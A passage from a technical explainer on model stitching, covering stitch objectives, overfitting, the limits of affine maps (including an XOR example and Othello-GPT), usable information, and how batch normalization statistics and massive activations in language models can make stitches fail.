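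where the weights C_l add up to 1 and are equal by default. Each fraction is the mismatch at one layer relative to the size of the receiver's activation there. The sum stops before the output layer, so the objective uses neither labels nor the receiver's answers. Putting all the weight on the stitch would give a version of direct matching, and putting it all on the last term would give a version of final-feature matching. With equal weights, some of the training signal comes from layers just after the stitch and has only a short way to travel back.

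Maps that direct matching rejects can score well on this objective. In the example with a and b, suppose the receiver's next layer replaces every value above 1 with 1. The receiver's own values −1, 9 and 10 then become −1, 1 and 1. The map 2a − 1 produces −1, 1 and 3, which also become −1, 1 and 1, so its mismatch is zero from that layer on. The least-squares map still gives the wrong value for the first input, so 2a − 1 has the lower loss under functional latent alignment.

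In experiments with several image classifiers, Athanasiadis and colleagues found that functional latent alignment usually gave better stitches than direct matching. In one test, the source had learned to classify images by coloured pixels that revealed the class. On several architectures, direct matching connected this source well to an ordinary receiver only at deep layers, while the other objectives also found working stitches at earlier layers. Athanasiadis and colleagues do not treat these additional stitches as evidence of real similarity, because the two networks relied on different evidence to classify images. But the stitches do show that direct matching can miss a working map in the family. No objective was best on every architecture, so a failure under one is a reason to try another.

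### Too few examples

A stitching layer can also fail because it was trained on too little data. An affine map between two layers that are each 4,096 wide has 4,096 × 4,096 weights and 4,096 offsets, or about 16.8 million parameters. With so many parameters and too few examples, training may produce a map that has a low loss on the training examples but works on little else, which is called *overfitting*.

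The arithmetic is simplest for direct matching. Each entry of the output vector has its own p = 4,097 parameters. With that many training vectors or fewer, the map can usually reproduce any target exactly, even random numbers. With n vectors, where n is larger than p, the part of the receiver's activation that no affine map can predict acts as noise. If that noise is independent and the activations are normally distributed, the expected squared errors are

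$$\text{training error}=\sigma^2\Big(1-\frac{p}{n}\Big),\qquad \text{error on new data}\approx\sigma^2\,\frac{n}{n-p},$$

where σ² is the size of the noise. With 8,194 vectors, the training error is half the noise and the error on new data is about twice the noise. With 40,970 vectors, the factors are 0.9 and 1.1. Real activations need more data than this suggests, because vectors from the same image or text resemble one another.

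Training loss and held-out loss (the loss on data that training did not use) help to tell overfitting from poor optimization. Suppose the intact receiver has a loss of 0.3 on both sets. Three failed stitches might look like this:

| Training loss | Held-out loss | Five restarts | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.9 | similar | too little data |
| 1.8 | 1.9 | one reaches 0.4 on both sets | poor optimization in the other four |
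| 1.8 | 1.9 | similar | poor optimization every time, or no good map in the family |

When direct matching has found a map, researchers can compare its task loss on the training data with the loss that task-loss training reached. If the trained map has the higher loss, training missed a better one. If it has the lower loss but does worse than the direct-matching map on held-out data, it has overfitted.

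This check would help explain why task-loss training after direct matching lowered test accuracy from 49.4% to 33.1% when DINOv2 was stitched into SigLIP2 at layer 2. The stitching layer may have overfitted the 14,260 labels, or the first training steps may have moved it out of a good region. Only the training loss could distinguish these explanations.

More data can reduce overfitting, and objectives that match features don't need labels. Mai and colleagues trained layer-22 stitches by final-feature matching on about 1.1 million general images instead of the fMoW training set. The stitch from DINOv2 into SigLIP2 reached 53.8% accuracy on fMoW, compared with 54.7% when trained on the fMoW images, so the smaller size of the fMoW set probably didn't limit that stitch.

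The held-out data also has to be varied enough. Athanasiadis and colleagues trained some stitching layers on only a subset of the classes and tested them on every class. Layers trained with functional latent alignment held up better than layers trained on the task. A held-out set drawn from the same few classes would have hidden the difference.

### When restarts agree

If restarts disagree, the best run sets a minimum for what the family can do. Agreement tells us less. Suppose a fraction r of random starts leads to a good map. The chance that n independent restarts all miss it is

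$$(1-r)^n .$$

If each restart has a 1% chance of finding the good map (r = 1%), fifty restarts all miss it about 61% of the time. With r = 5%, they all miss it about 8% of the time. For a layer with millions of weights, r may be so small that no practical number of restarts would help.

Runs with similar accuracy may produce quite different maps. Csiszárik and colleagues tested weighted averages of pairs of successful stitching matrices trained from different random starts. The averages worked about as well as the originals on most layers, but not on the first three. The original matrices had high accuracy there too, so training had ended in separate regions of low loss. A loss with several such regions may have a better one that no run has reached. Starting from final-feature matching or a least-squares solution is then a stronger test than fifty more random starts, because random weights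 are very unlikely to land near those solutions.

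## When the stitching layer cannot express the map that is needed

Better training helps only if the stitch family contains a good map. If it doesn't, random restarts, informed starts and more data will all fail, and the two networks can look incompatible. Yet the family may lack only a small operation, such as stretching one direction, copying a value from a neighbouring position, or multiplying two numbers.

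### What each family can undo

In the earlier example, the source has activation (s, r) and the receiver has activation (2r, s + 1). A permutation, which only reorders neurons, can turn the source's vector into (r, s), but it can't double r or add 1. A rotation can't either, because it preserves lengths and angles. A linear map (a matrix without a constant vector) can produce (2r, s), but only an affine map, which also adds a constant vector, can produce (2r, s + 1).

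| Family | Differences it can undo | Differences it can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| Permutations | order of the neurons | scaling, mixing, offsets |
| Rotations, including reflections | order, and any other change of axes that preserves lengths and angles | stretching, offsets |
| Linear maps of rank k | linear changes confined to k directions | anything outside those directions |
| Affine maps | reordering, rotation, stretching, linear mixing, offsets | nonlinear changes |

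Bansal and colleagues treat the choice of stitching family as a choice of which differences to ignore. If the family contains every permutation, the order of the neurons can't affect the penalty, and if it contains every rotation, neither can the choice of axes. Any other difference counts toward the penalty, however trivial.

Ordinary networks usually differ by more than the order of their neurons. Csiszárik and colleagues tested this by adding a term to the loss that pushed the entries of the stitching matrix towards zero. If the neurons of two 64-neuron layers corresponded one to one, a matrix with 98.4% zeros would be enough. But the accuracy of direct matching dropped sharply once about 80–90% of the entries were zero. Task-loss matching held up better, but they still concluded that two representations typically don't correspond neuron to neuron. We should therefore expect a permutation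 stitch to fail even on pairs that an affine map joins almost perfectly. Rotations did much better than permutations, and on later layers the best rotation was as accurate as the least-squares linear map.

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, compared families of maps on 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 trained image networks. They measured how much of the variance in one layer's activations a map from the other layer could predict. In every pair, rotations predicted the least, rotations with one overall scaling factor predicted more, and affine maps predicted the most. The best maps must follow this order because each family contains the previous one, so the experiment mainly confirms that the fits were good. Almudévar and Ortega also left out every pair that joined a convolutional network to a fully connected one, because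 they wanted to separate differences in representation from structural mismatches, and stitching across architectures involves both.

### Which directions a low-rank map keeps

The *rank* of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which its output can vary. Researchers may choose a low rank to reduce the number of weights. An affine map between layers of width 4,096 has 16.8 million weights, but sending everything through a bottleneck of 64 numbers cuts that to about 524,000. The widths of the layers can also limit the rank. If the source's layer is 64 wide and the receiver's is 512 wide, the output of an affine stitch can vary in at most 64 directions. This may contribute to the finding by Bansal and colleagues that narrow networks' early layers don't help wide ones, although the wide network's features may also be better.

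When the rank is too low to keep everything, direct matching and task-loss matching can keep different things. Suppose source and receiver both have the activation (u, v). The first number, u, has a variance of 10,000 and nothing to do with the class. The second, v, is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, so its variance is 1 if the classes are equally common. The receiver looks only at the sign of v. A perfect stitch exists, since the identity map will do, but suppose the stitching layer may only have rank 1:

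| Rank-1 map | Output | Variance explained | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best direct match | (u, 0) | 99.99% | 50% |
| Best task-loss match | (0, v) | 0.01% | 100% |

Direct matching keeps u because losing it would add 10,000 to the mean squared error, while losing v adds only 1. The receiver then gets v = 0 for every input and has to guess. The explained variance is still almost perfect, so it doesn't reveal the failure.

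The rank limit forces this choice. An unrestricted least-squares map fits each output number separately, so it would recover v exactly no matter how large u was.

Csiszárik and colleagues found the same gap in the Tiny-10 networks. They limited the stitching layer to rank 4, 8 or 16 and compared the best direct match, which again has a formula, with a bottleneck layer trained on the task loss. Task-loss matching was clearly more accurate at the same rank, and results in ResNet-20 were similar. They concluded that the size of a direction in activation space doesn't correspond directly to how much information it carries. A low-rank direct match may therefore fail because it kept the wrong directions, even if the receiver needs no more directions than the map allows.

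### Positions, tokens and grid sizes

The standard stitching layer is a 1×1 convolution in image networks and a per-token map in transformers. It can't move information from one position to another, as the earlier example of the shifted grid showed.

Suppose a language model has copied each word's identity into the vector for the next word by layer 8, while another model does so at layer 10. A per-token stitch after layer 8, with the slower model as the source, can't supply the copied words. The receiver's remaining layers might do the copying themselves, but they have no particular reason to, because in the intact receiver the job was already done. The stitch could fail even if the two models work in the same way and differ only in timing. (Two language models that divide text into tokens differently may not even have corresponding positions.)

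A larger convolution can use information from nearby positions. Bansal and colleagues tried 1×1, 3×3, 5×5, 7×7 and 9×9 convolutions as stitching layers between two ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random weights. Kernel size made very little difference to the test error, which is good evidence that stitching this kind of pair doesn't require mixing positions. However, both networks had the same sequence of grid sizes, and the 1×1 stitch already worked well, so a larger one had little room to improve on it. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a larger convolution would fix a failed stitch between networks that organise the image differently.

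When the grids differ in size, the stitch also needs a resizing step, which can destroy information before it reaches the trainable part. For example, in the standard versions of two image classifiers, the first stage of ResNet-50 produces a 56 × 56 grid of vectors, while the last stage of Swin-Tiny works on a 7 × 7 grid. Each receiver position then corresponds to a block of 64 source positions. Suppose a feature is +1 across the left half of a block and −1 across the right half. Averaging the block gives 0, the same result as for a block where the feature is 0 everywhere, so no later map can recover the difference. A learned convolution over the whole block could preserve it. Hernandez and colleagues partly attributed their failed forward stitches to this kind of information loss.

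Traft (2026), in *Bridging Large Gaps in Neural Network Representations with Model Stitching*, joined layers like these. He resized the source's grid by interpolation, replaced the usual stitching layer with a more complex nonlinear one, and used bottlenecks to save computation. The lower layers of a ResNet-50 could then feed the upper layers of a Swin-Tiny with ImageNet accuracy close to that of the original networks. So if the usual layer failed on such a pair, that wouldn't show that the source had lost the information or that the receiver couldn't use it.

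The success also doesn't show that the two layers hold the same information in slightly different formats. The receiver's skipped layers normally turn simple local features into the complex ones its upper layers need. A stitching layer that goes directly from low layers to high ones has to replace much of that computation, and a nonlinear layer may be powerful enough to do it.

### A code that no affine map can read

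Even at a single position, an affine map may be unable to extract information that the source contains. Suppose the source's activation consists of two independent numbers, a and b, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The receiver's activation is their product, c = ab, and its later layers output "yes" when c is positive. This is the exclusive-or (XOR) problem in slightly different notation.

| a | b | c = ab | Affine rule, a + b − 1 |
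|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −3 |

Direct matching with an affine map explains none of the variance in c. Neither a nor b alone helps predict the product, so the best least-squares map outputs 0 for every input.

An affine map can get three of the four cases right, as the last column shows, but not all four. The map's output has the form αa + βb + γ. Its outputs for the two "yes" cases add up to 2γ, and so do its outputs for the two "no" cases. To get every case right, the first sum would have to be positive and the second negative, which is impossible.

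Training might not even reach 75%. If the receiver turns c into a probability with the usual logistic function, the affine map with the lowest cross-entropy is again the one that outputs 0 everywhere, which gives a probability of 50% for every input. Performance would then collapse to chance on every restart.

One small hidden layer removes the problem. Since a + b is 2, 0 or −2, the product is

$$ab = |a+b| - 1,$$

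and two standard hidden units, max(0, a + b) and max(0, −a − b), add up to |a + b|. The stitch then gets 100%. The whole penalty was family gap.

The networks in this example may still be very similar. Perhaps the source computes the product one layer later, in which case moving the stitch by one layer would fix it. Stitching from the receiver back into the source also works. The source's later layers multiply whatever two numbers they get, so an affine map can send c to the pair (c, 1), whose product is c. This reverse stitch is perfect, although the forward stitch fails completely. Almudévar and Ortega argue that a claim of functional similarity needs good stitches in both directions. For the same reason, a failure in one direction should prompt a test of the other before anyone tries to explain the failure.

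### Information that is present but not usable

The XOR source has everything it needs to answer the question, yet an affine map gets nothing out of it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, gave a definition of information that captures this. Choose a set 𝒱 of allowed predictors, which they call the *predictive family*. Let C₀ be the lowest cross-entropy that any predictor in 𝒱 can achieve when it has to predict Y without any input, and let C₁ be the lowest it can achieve when it knows Z. The *usable information* from Z to Y is the improvement:

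$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z\to Y)=C_0-C_1 .$$

If 𝒱 contains every possible predictor, the usable information equals Shannon's mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. With a smaller family, it can be much less. In the XOR example, the best affine predictor has an average log loss of 1 bit, the same as a guess made without any input, so the usable information is zero. A predictor with a small hidden layer can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, which makes the usable information 1 bit.

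Xu and colleagues illustrate the idea with encrypted messages. An intercepted message contains the sender's plans in Shannon's sense, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but an ordinary reader without the key can't use them. Decrypting the message creates usable information without adding any Shannon information. The layers of a neural network do something similar when they turn pixels into features that let a simple classifier find the answer. Two networks can therefore hold the same information at a given layer but differ in how much of it is usable.

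Almudévar and Ortega connect this definition to stitching. Let Z₁ be the source's activation, Z₂ the receiver's, and h the receiver's later layers. If the predictive family consists of h alone and h preceded by each allowed stitching layer T, then

$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z_2\to Y\mid Z_1)=\max\Big(0,\ \inf_{T\in\mathcal S}\mathcal L(h\circ T)-\mathcal L(h)\Big),$$

where ℒ is the cross-entropy. The left side is the usable information about the answer that the receiver's activation adds to the source's. The right side is the stitch penalty, with negative values replaced by zero. Since the family on the left is built from the receiver and the stitching layers, the equation is close to a restatement of the penalty. But it does make clear how to word the result. A large penalty means that the source lacks information that *these* stitching layers can make usable for *this* receiver.

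The result of a stitch also depends on the task used to score it. In another experiment, Almudévar and Ortega stitched networks trained on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100, then scored the same activations on twenty broader classes, using a new output layer. Apart from rare exceptions, which they attributed to training noise, the pairs were at least as similar on the broad task as on the fine one. A family of stitching layers can be too narrow to preserve the difference between a maple and an oak but still wide enough to preserve the fact that both are trees.

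### The Othello example

A code can look nonlinear because researchers probe for the wrong variable. A well-known example is Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. In the original work, linear probes did badly at reading from its activations whether a square held a black or a white piece, while probes with a hidden layer did well. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes could read whether the piece belonged to the player about to move. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) lists the model as an example of a nonlinear code but also refers readers to Nanda's work.

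The two questions are related by the same product as in the XOR example. Let t be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. For an occupied square, let m be +1 if the piece belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Then tm is +1 for a black piece and −1 for a white one.

A stitch might join a source Othello model with a linear code for t and m to a receiver with a linear code for colour. A linear probe can read t and m from the source and colour from the receiver, but no affine map can supply the receiver with colours. Even when both networks use linear codes, an affine stitch can work only if the variables the receiver needs are linear in the source.

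This failure would be easy to fix. The players nearly always take turns, so t depends almost entirely on whether the move number is odd or even. Using one affine map for odd moves and another for even moves would therefore handle nearly every position. The standard family does not allow this because it uses the same map at every token.

It is unclear how often real language models present this problem. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes small recurrent networks with clearly nonlinear codes for sequences of symbols, but says that, as of 2025, nobody had found a pretrained large language model that used a nonlinear code for a variable with a demonstrated causal role. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, found that affine maps carried features effectively between language models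 of different sizes. These results make an affine family a reasonable first choice but not a safe one, because most searches for such variables have used linear methods, which are poorly suited to finding nonlinear codes.

### Maps that match almost anything

After an affine stitch fails, one can try a more flexible map, but a flexible enough map succeeds whether or not the networks have anything in common. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) studies this problem in causal abstraction, a related method that tests whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm.

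The test uses an invertible *alignment map* to convert a layer's activation into new coordinates, some of which stand for a variable in the algorithm. Researchers replace those coordinates with their values from a different input, convert the result back, and let the network continue. The test passes if the network's answer changes as the algorithm predicts, and the share of passes is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. As with a stitching layer, researchers freeze the network and train only the map, here to raise this accuracy.

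Sutter and colleagues proved that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, every network that solves a task passes the test for every algorithm that solves it. The proof makes some further assumptions:

- There are at most countably many possible inputs.
- No layer gives two different inputs the same activation.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible answer.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

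They consider these assumptions mild but acknowledge that some networks violate them. The argument resembles the one for unlimited stitching layers because in both cases the map can do all the computation itself.

Experiments by Sutter and colleagues suggest that this worry also applies in practice. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to complete sentences such as "Ana and Ben went out, and Ben gave a book to" with the right name. The algorithm's variable recorded the order in which the names appeared. With a nonlinear alignment map, even untrained models reached perfect accuracy on the test, and so did some that couldn't do the task. With a linear map, the 410-million-parameter model came close to perfect accuracy only once it was fully trained, and its score during training roughly followed its ability to do the task.

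The same effect appeared in a second task, in which a small network had to classify two pairs of vectors as alike if both pairs contained equal vectors or both contained unequal ones. The scores for two proposed algorithms dropped substantially at the third layer with linear alignment maps, but not with nonlinear ones. The drop therefore does not establish that the network no longer held the algorithms' variables there. However, the nonlinear maps also scored above 80% on a network with random weights, so their success is poor evidence that the trained network used those variables.

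A nonlinear stitching layer can still be too weak to express the map that is needed. For a third algorithm, which copies the first vector, even the nonlinear map scored only about 50%. Further tests suggested that the network's activations contained the vector but that the map lacked the capacity to extract it.

Sutter and colleagues call the choice between maps that may be too simple and maps that may compute the answer themselves the *non-linear representation dilemma*, and they don't claim to have solved it. They advise using linear maps when there is reason to believe that the relevant features are linear, and otherwise making some explicit trade-off between accuracy and complexity. They also found that the learned nonlinear map did badly when the test sentences used names that weren't in the training set. This kind of failure is a useful warning sign, because a stitching layer that has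 only converted one format into another should have less trouble with new kinds of input than one that has memorised answers.

If a nonlinear layer makes a failed stitch succeed, the affine family may have been too narrow, or the new layer may be doing the task itself. Tests of a wider family therefore need a random source for comparison. Affine layers can have the same problem, since Balogh and Jelasity found that training one on the task loss could make very distant layers look highly similar.

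### Where an affine map must exist

There is one place where theory guarantees an affine map. Suppose two networks give exactly the same probabilities for every input, and each computes them with an affine layer followed by the usual softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. Let φ(x) be the source's last hidden activation and ψ(x) the receiver's. The logarithm of the ratio between the probability of any answer and that of a fixed reference answer is an affine function of the hidden activation. Since the probabilities agree, these log-ratios must agree as well:

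$$W\varphi(x)+\beta = V\psi(x)+\gamma .$$

Here each row of W or V belongs to one answer, and β and γ are constant vectors. If the receiver's hidden layer is d wide and V has d independent rows, we can keep just those rows and solve for the receiver's activation:

$$\psi(x)=V^{-1}\big(W\varphi(x)+\beta-\gamma\big).$$

The right side is an affine map of the source's activation. Roeder, Metz and Kingma proved a general version of this result in 2020 under the name *linear identifiability*.

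The condition on V requires more possible answers than the last hidden layer has dimensions. A language model with 50,000 tokens and a width of 4,096 can meet it easily. ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 can't, because ten classes give only nine log-ratios, while the last hidden layer has 512 dimensions. A perfect stitch still exists if the two models' probabilities agree, since the stitching layer only has to reproduce the nine log-ratios. The two models' activations may be unrelated in the other directions.

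Exact agreement is a demanding condition, and nearly equal probabilities don't guarantee that a nearly affine map relates the two networks' activations. Suppose one network gives a wrong answer a probability of 10⁻⁶ and another gives it 10⁻¹². Both probabilities are close to zero, so the difference barely affects the loss. But the corresponding log-ratios differ by about 13.8, and that difference has to come from the hidden activations or the weights applied to them.

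The guarantee also covers only the last hidden layer, because the derivation requires that nothing nonlinear come between the activation and the log-ratios. At an earlier layer, the two networks in the XOR pair can give identical answers to every input while one still holds a and b separately and the other already holds their product, so no affine map leads from the first to the second. The success of affine stitches at the middle layers of ordinary image classifiers is an experimental finding about those classifiers. For a new kind of network pair, the theory gives no reason to expect an affine stitch at a middle layer to succeed.

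## Mismatched normalization and unfamiliar activations

Many image networks have batch normalization layers, which store the means and variances of the activations they received during training. When a stitch feeds such a network activations with a different mean or variance, the stored values no longer match, and the stitched network can fail even if the source supplies all the information the receiver needs.

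### What batch normalization stores

*Batch normalization* gives each unit of a layer a standard mean and spread. If z is the unit's value, the layer outputs

$$\mathrm{BN}(z)=\gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta ,$$

where μ and σ² are the unit's mean and variance, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are a learned scale and offset. During training, the layer computes μ and σ² from the current batch of examples and keeps running averages of both. At test time it uses the stored averages, so that the answer for one image doesn't depend on the other images in the batch.

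Suppose a receiver unit has a stored mean of 2 and a stored standard deviation of 2, with γ = 1 and β = 0. The receiver's own activations leave the layer with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If stitched activations arrive with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, they leave with mean (0.5 − 2)/2 = −0.75 and standard deviation 0.5/2 = 0.25. A ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, often comes next. If the values are normally distributed, zero is three standard deviations above the stitched mean, so the ReLU passes about 0.1% of inputs instead of half.

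One silent unit rarely matters, but if most of the layer's units go silent, the next layer gets nearly the same vector for every input, and performance collapses. The damage also depends on the offset. With β = 2, nearly all the shifted values would still be positive, and the unit would still carry information at a reduced scale.

An affine stitch that feeds the unit directly can correct the mismatch. Here, multiplying by 4 is enough to give the stitched activations a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. A permutation can't do this, and a rotation can enlarge one unit's values only by shrinking others. If every source unit has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, the average square is 0.5 per unit, while matching the receiver requires 8, so no rotation can match every unit.

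Correcting the first normalization layer doesn't guarantee that later ones get the right statistics. Suppose a unit's values should be normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but the stitch outputs +1 and −1 equally often. The mean and standard deviation still match those stored in the first layer. After the ReLU, however, the average is 0.5 instead of about 0.4, so the next normalization layer's stored mean doesn't match its input.

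Freezing the receiver's weights may not freeze its statistics. In the PyTorch library, a batch normalization layer left in training mode keeps updating its averages even when its weights are frozen. The stitching layer then trains with a receiver whose statistics follow the stitched activations. If the researchers restore the original statistics for testing, the stitch may do badly on data it had fitted well, which looks like overfitting. To distinguish this from overfitting, they can measure the training loss again with the original statistics. If they keep the new statistics, they have unintentionally changed the receiver.

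### Re-estimating the statistics

Researchers sometimes *recalibrate* a network by replacing its stored means and variances with new ones, measured while running a set of examples through it, without updating any learned weights. *Switchable Activation Networks* (2026) recommends this for networks that switch off some of their units at test time, because the remaining activations no longer have the statistics recorded in training. *DeepWeightFlow* (2026) uses it on image classifiers whose weights come from a generative model, and reports that recalibrating on a small sample significantly improved their accuracy.

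Recalibrating the stitched network would set the example unit's stored mean and standard deviation both to 0.5, and the ReLU would again pass half of the inputs. But the later layers would then differ from the original receiver's. If we gave the recalibrated unit the receiver's own activations, their normalized values would have mean 3 and standard deviation 4, and the ReLU would pass 77% of them.

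Recalibration can also make corrections that no affine stitch can. The stitching layer acts at only one place, while recalibration adjusts the scale and offset of every unit in every later normalization layer, with nonlinear functions in between. A good score after recalibration shows that the receiver's learned weights can use the source's activations once the statistics are adapted to them. It's best to report this score next to the score without recalibration. If recalibration turns a failed stitch into a good one, mismatched statistics caused much of the failure.

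If recalibration doesn't help, that is weaker evidence, because new statistics can also do harm. *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (2026) uses a network that estimates a spacecraft's orientation from images. Re-estimating the statistics of every batch normalization layer in the network's frozen main part on synthetic images raised the error on those same images from 1.030 to 1.394 radians, and also raised it on both sets of real images. But in a version with its last stage adapted to the task, replacing that stage's statistics with ones from real images lowered the error on real images.

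The timing of recalibration can also matter. *Network of Theseus (like the ship)* (2025) replaces a network's layers part by part, training each new part to match the old one's activations. Recalibrating during this matching hurt later performance, so the procedure keeps the statistics frozen during matching and recalibrates afterwards.

Bansal and colleagues handled the statistics inside the stitch. For convolutional networks, their stitching layer is a batch normalization layer, a 1×1 convolution and a second batch normalization layer. At test time, all three are affine, so together they amount to a single affine map. The extra layers do not enlarge the stitch family, and Bansal and colleagues say that they only help optimization. The first puts all the source's units on a common scale, which usually makes training easier. The second has a learned scale and offset for each output unit,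 so training can set that unit's mean and spread directly. (Their stitching layer for vision transformers was a plain linear map.)

Putting batch normalization layers on both sides would also spoil a test of permutations or rotations. These layers can stretch and shift the activations, so the test would allow a wider family of maps than permutations or rotations alone.

### An analogy from merged networks

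The clearest evidence of how much damage altered activation statistics can do comes from *merging*, which averages the weights of two trained networks. *REPAIR* (Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues, 2022) merged pairs of separately trained networks after reordering the neurons of one to match the other's as closely as possible. The merged networks still performed badly, and the variance of their activations shrank from layer to layer.

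Before any nonlinearity, a first-layer unit in the merged network outputs the average of the two original units, X₁ and X₂. If these have equal variance and correlation ρ, then

$$\mathrm{Var}\!\left(\frac{X_1+X_2}{2}\right)=\frac{1+\rho}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(X_1).$$

Two identical units would keep their full variance, but Jordan and colleagues found that matched units typically had a correlation of about 0.4, which leaves 70% of the variance. They expected the loss to compound with depth, though they had no proof for deeper layers. If every layer kept 70%, about 3% would remain after ten layers. They measured a more than tenfold drop in variance by the last layers of a ResNet-50.

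Their correction, also called REPAIR, rescales and shifts each unit until its mean and standard deviation equal the average of those in the two original networks. It doesn't change which neurons correspond to which, but the merged networks improved greatly:

| Merged networks | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 66.0% | 94.1% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | below 1% | 56.5% |
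| Wide ResNet-20 with batch normalization, CIFAR-10 | 32.3% | 94.4% |
| Wide ResNet-20 with layer normalization, CIFAR-10 | 90.3% | 93.2% |

In networks with batch normalization after every convolution, applying the correction to the convolutions alone is equivalent to recalibrating the batch normalization statistics. The last two rows compare batch normalization with *layer normalization*, which recomputes its statistics for each input. Jordan and colleagues suggest that this recomputation keeps variance losses from compounding.

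Merging is only an analogy for stitching. It changes the weights of every layer, while stitching leaves the receiver's weights unchanged and introduces a mismatch at a single point, where an affine map can rescale the activations. So these results show that wrong statistics alone can make a good network useless, but not how often this happens in a stitch.

Direct matching does have its own form of shrinkage. A least-squares map with a constant term gets each unit's mean right on the data used for the fit. But if it explains a fraction R² of the unit's variance, its output has only that fraction of the variance:

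$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{stitched unit})=R^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\text{receiver's unit}).$$

*NinaXander* (Kotama, Hayashi et al., 2026) fitted affine maps between the activations of two frozen language models, the recurrent model RWKV and the transformer Pythia. Averaged over five layers, the maps from RWKV to Pythia explained 48.7% of the variance, and the maps from Pythia to RWKV explained 53.5%. We should therefore expect stitched activations to have about half the variance of the receiving model's own activations, or about 70% of the standard deviation.

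Reduced spread can matter most for units that are active only occasionally. A unit with mean −1 and standard deviation 1 is positive for 16% of inputs, but if its standard deviation shrinks to 0.7, it is positive for only 8%. Dividing the deviation from the mean by 0.7 restores the correct spread and keeps the map affine. But this rescaling raises the squared error from 51% of the unit's variance to 60%, so direct matching would never produce the rescaled map, even where the receiver works better with it.

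### Normalization in transformers

Most transformers use layer normalization or the simpler *RMS normalization*, neither of which stores means or variances. RMS normalization divides each token's vector by its length. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write it as

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)=\sqrt d\,\frac{h}{\|h\|},$$

where d is the number of entries in h. (They leave out a learned scale, which can be absorbed into the next layer's weights.) If a stitch delivers a vector in the right direction but a quarter of the right length, the normalized vector is still exactly right.

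The length still matters elsewhere. In the usual design, each block of the transformer reads a normalized copy of h and adds its output to the unnormalized h:

$$h_{\text{next}}=h+F(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)).$$

F is the block's computation, and its output is the usual size regardless of the length of h. If h is four times too short, the block's output is four times too large relative to h. After a few blocks, the direction of h can also be wrong. An affine stitch can correct the length of h at the start, but a rotation can't.

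### Very large activations

Fresh normalization is also sensitive to a single huge entry. In many language models, a few entries of the vector become very large at one or a few tokens, usually including the first. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes these entries as hundreds or thousands of times the typical size and nearly the same for every input. It also cites evidence that removing them can make a model worse.

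Their size differs greatly between models. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, May 2026) compared 24 recent open models from eight families on the same 5,000 texts. The largest activation was lowest in the Qwen3.5 models, at between 100 and 1,000, and highest in Gemma3-27B-it, at about 700,000. In 22 of the 24 models, it occurred in the *residual stream*, the running vector h to which each block adds its output. Stitches between language models usually join them at the residual stream.

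Sun and colleagues traced how these values arise and disappear in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks add them, they persist through the middle of the network, and a few late blocks cancel them by adding values of opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, which they count as having 64 blocks, block 4 adds the values and block 62 cancels them. In the seven models they tested, at least 98% of vocabulary tokens produced these values when placed first in a text. After normalization, the affected tokens have nearly identical vectors, and many attention heads attend to them by default when no other token is relevant.

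A stitch that gets the huge value wrong therefore also changes the other entries after normalization. Take a vector with 4,096 entries, one equal to 2,000 and the rest about 1 in size. RMS normalization turns the large entry into about 64 and the others into about 0.03. If the stitch outputs 20 instead of 2,000, the large entry becomes about 19 and the others about 0.95, thirty times their usual size. Later tokens can all attend to the first token, so the error can affect the whole text.

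A stitch can also fail because of where the researchers cut the two networks. If the source's layer comes before the block that creates the huge values and the receiver's layer comes after it, the same affine map must turn source vectors of ordinary size into 2,000 at the first token and ordinary values everywhere else. In Llama 2 7B, the block that does this roughly squares one component of its input, which an affine map can't do. The map may still succeed if some direction in the source's activations separates the first token from all others. Without such a direction, the stitch could fail even if the same two networks could be stitched at other layers.

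The presence of these values says little about how well a model predicts text. Sun and colleagues trained several 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their normalization. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower values are better:

| Normalization | Perplexity | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| RMS normalization before each block | 10.1 | 3,818 |
| RMS normalization before and after each block | 9.8 | 520 |
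| A bounded function applied to each entry | 10.0 | 153 |

Training settings also had a large effect on the largest activations. Without *weight decay*, a standard method of keeping weights small, the largest activation in the first of these models rose from 3,818 to 12,275, while its perplexity rose only to 10.4. If a stitch fails because only one of the models has such huge activations, the cause may be an ordinary design choice.

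Standardizing the activations before fitting doesn't remove the problem. Kotama and colleagues subtract each entry's mean and divide by its standard deviation, computed separately for each layer. This is a sensible correction for differences in scale between models. But suppose an entry is 2,000 at the first of 112 tokens (the length of their training sequences) and varies with a standard deviation of 1 at the others. Its overall standard deviation is about 188, so standardization shrinks the ordinary variation to about 0.005. A squared-error fit would give almost no weight to that variation, even if the receiver uses it.

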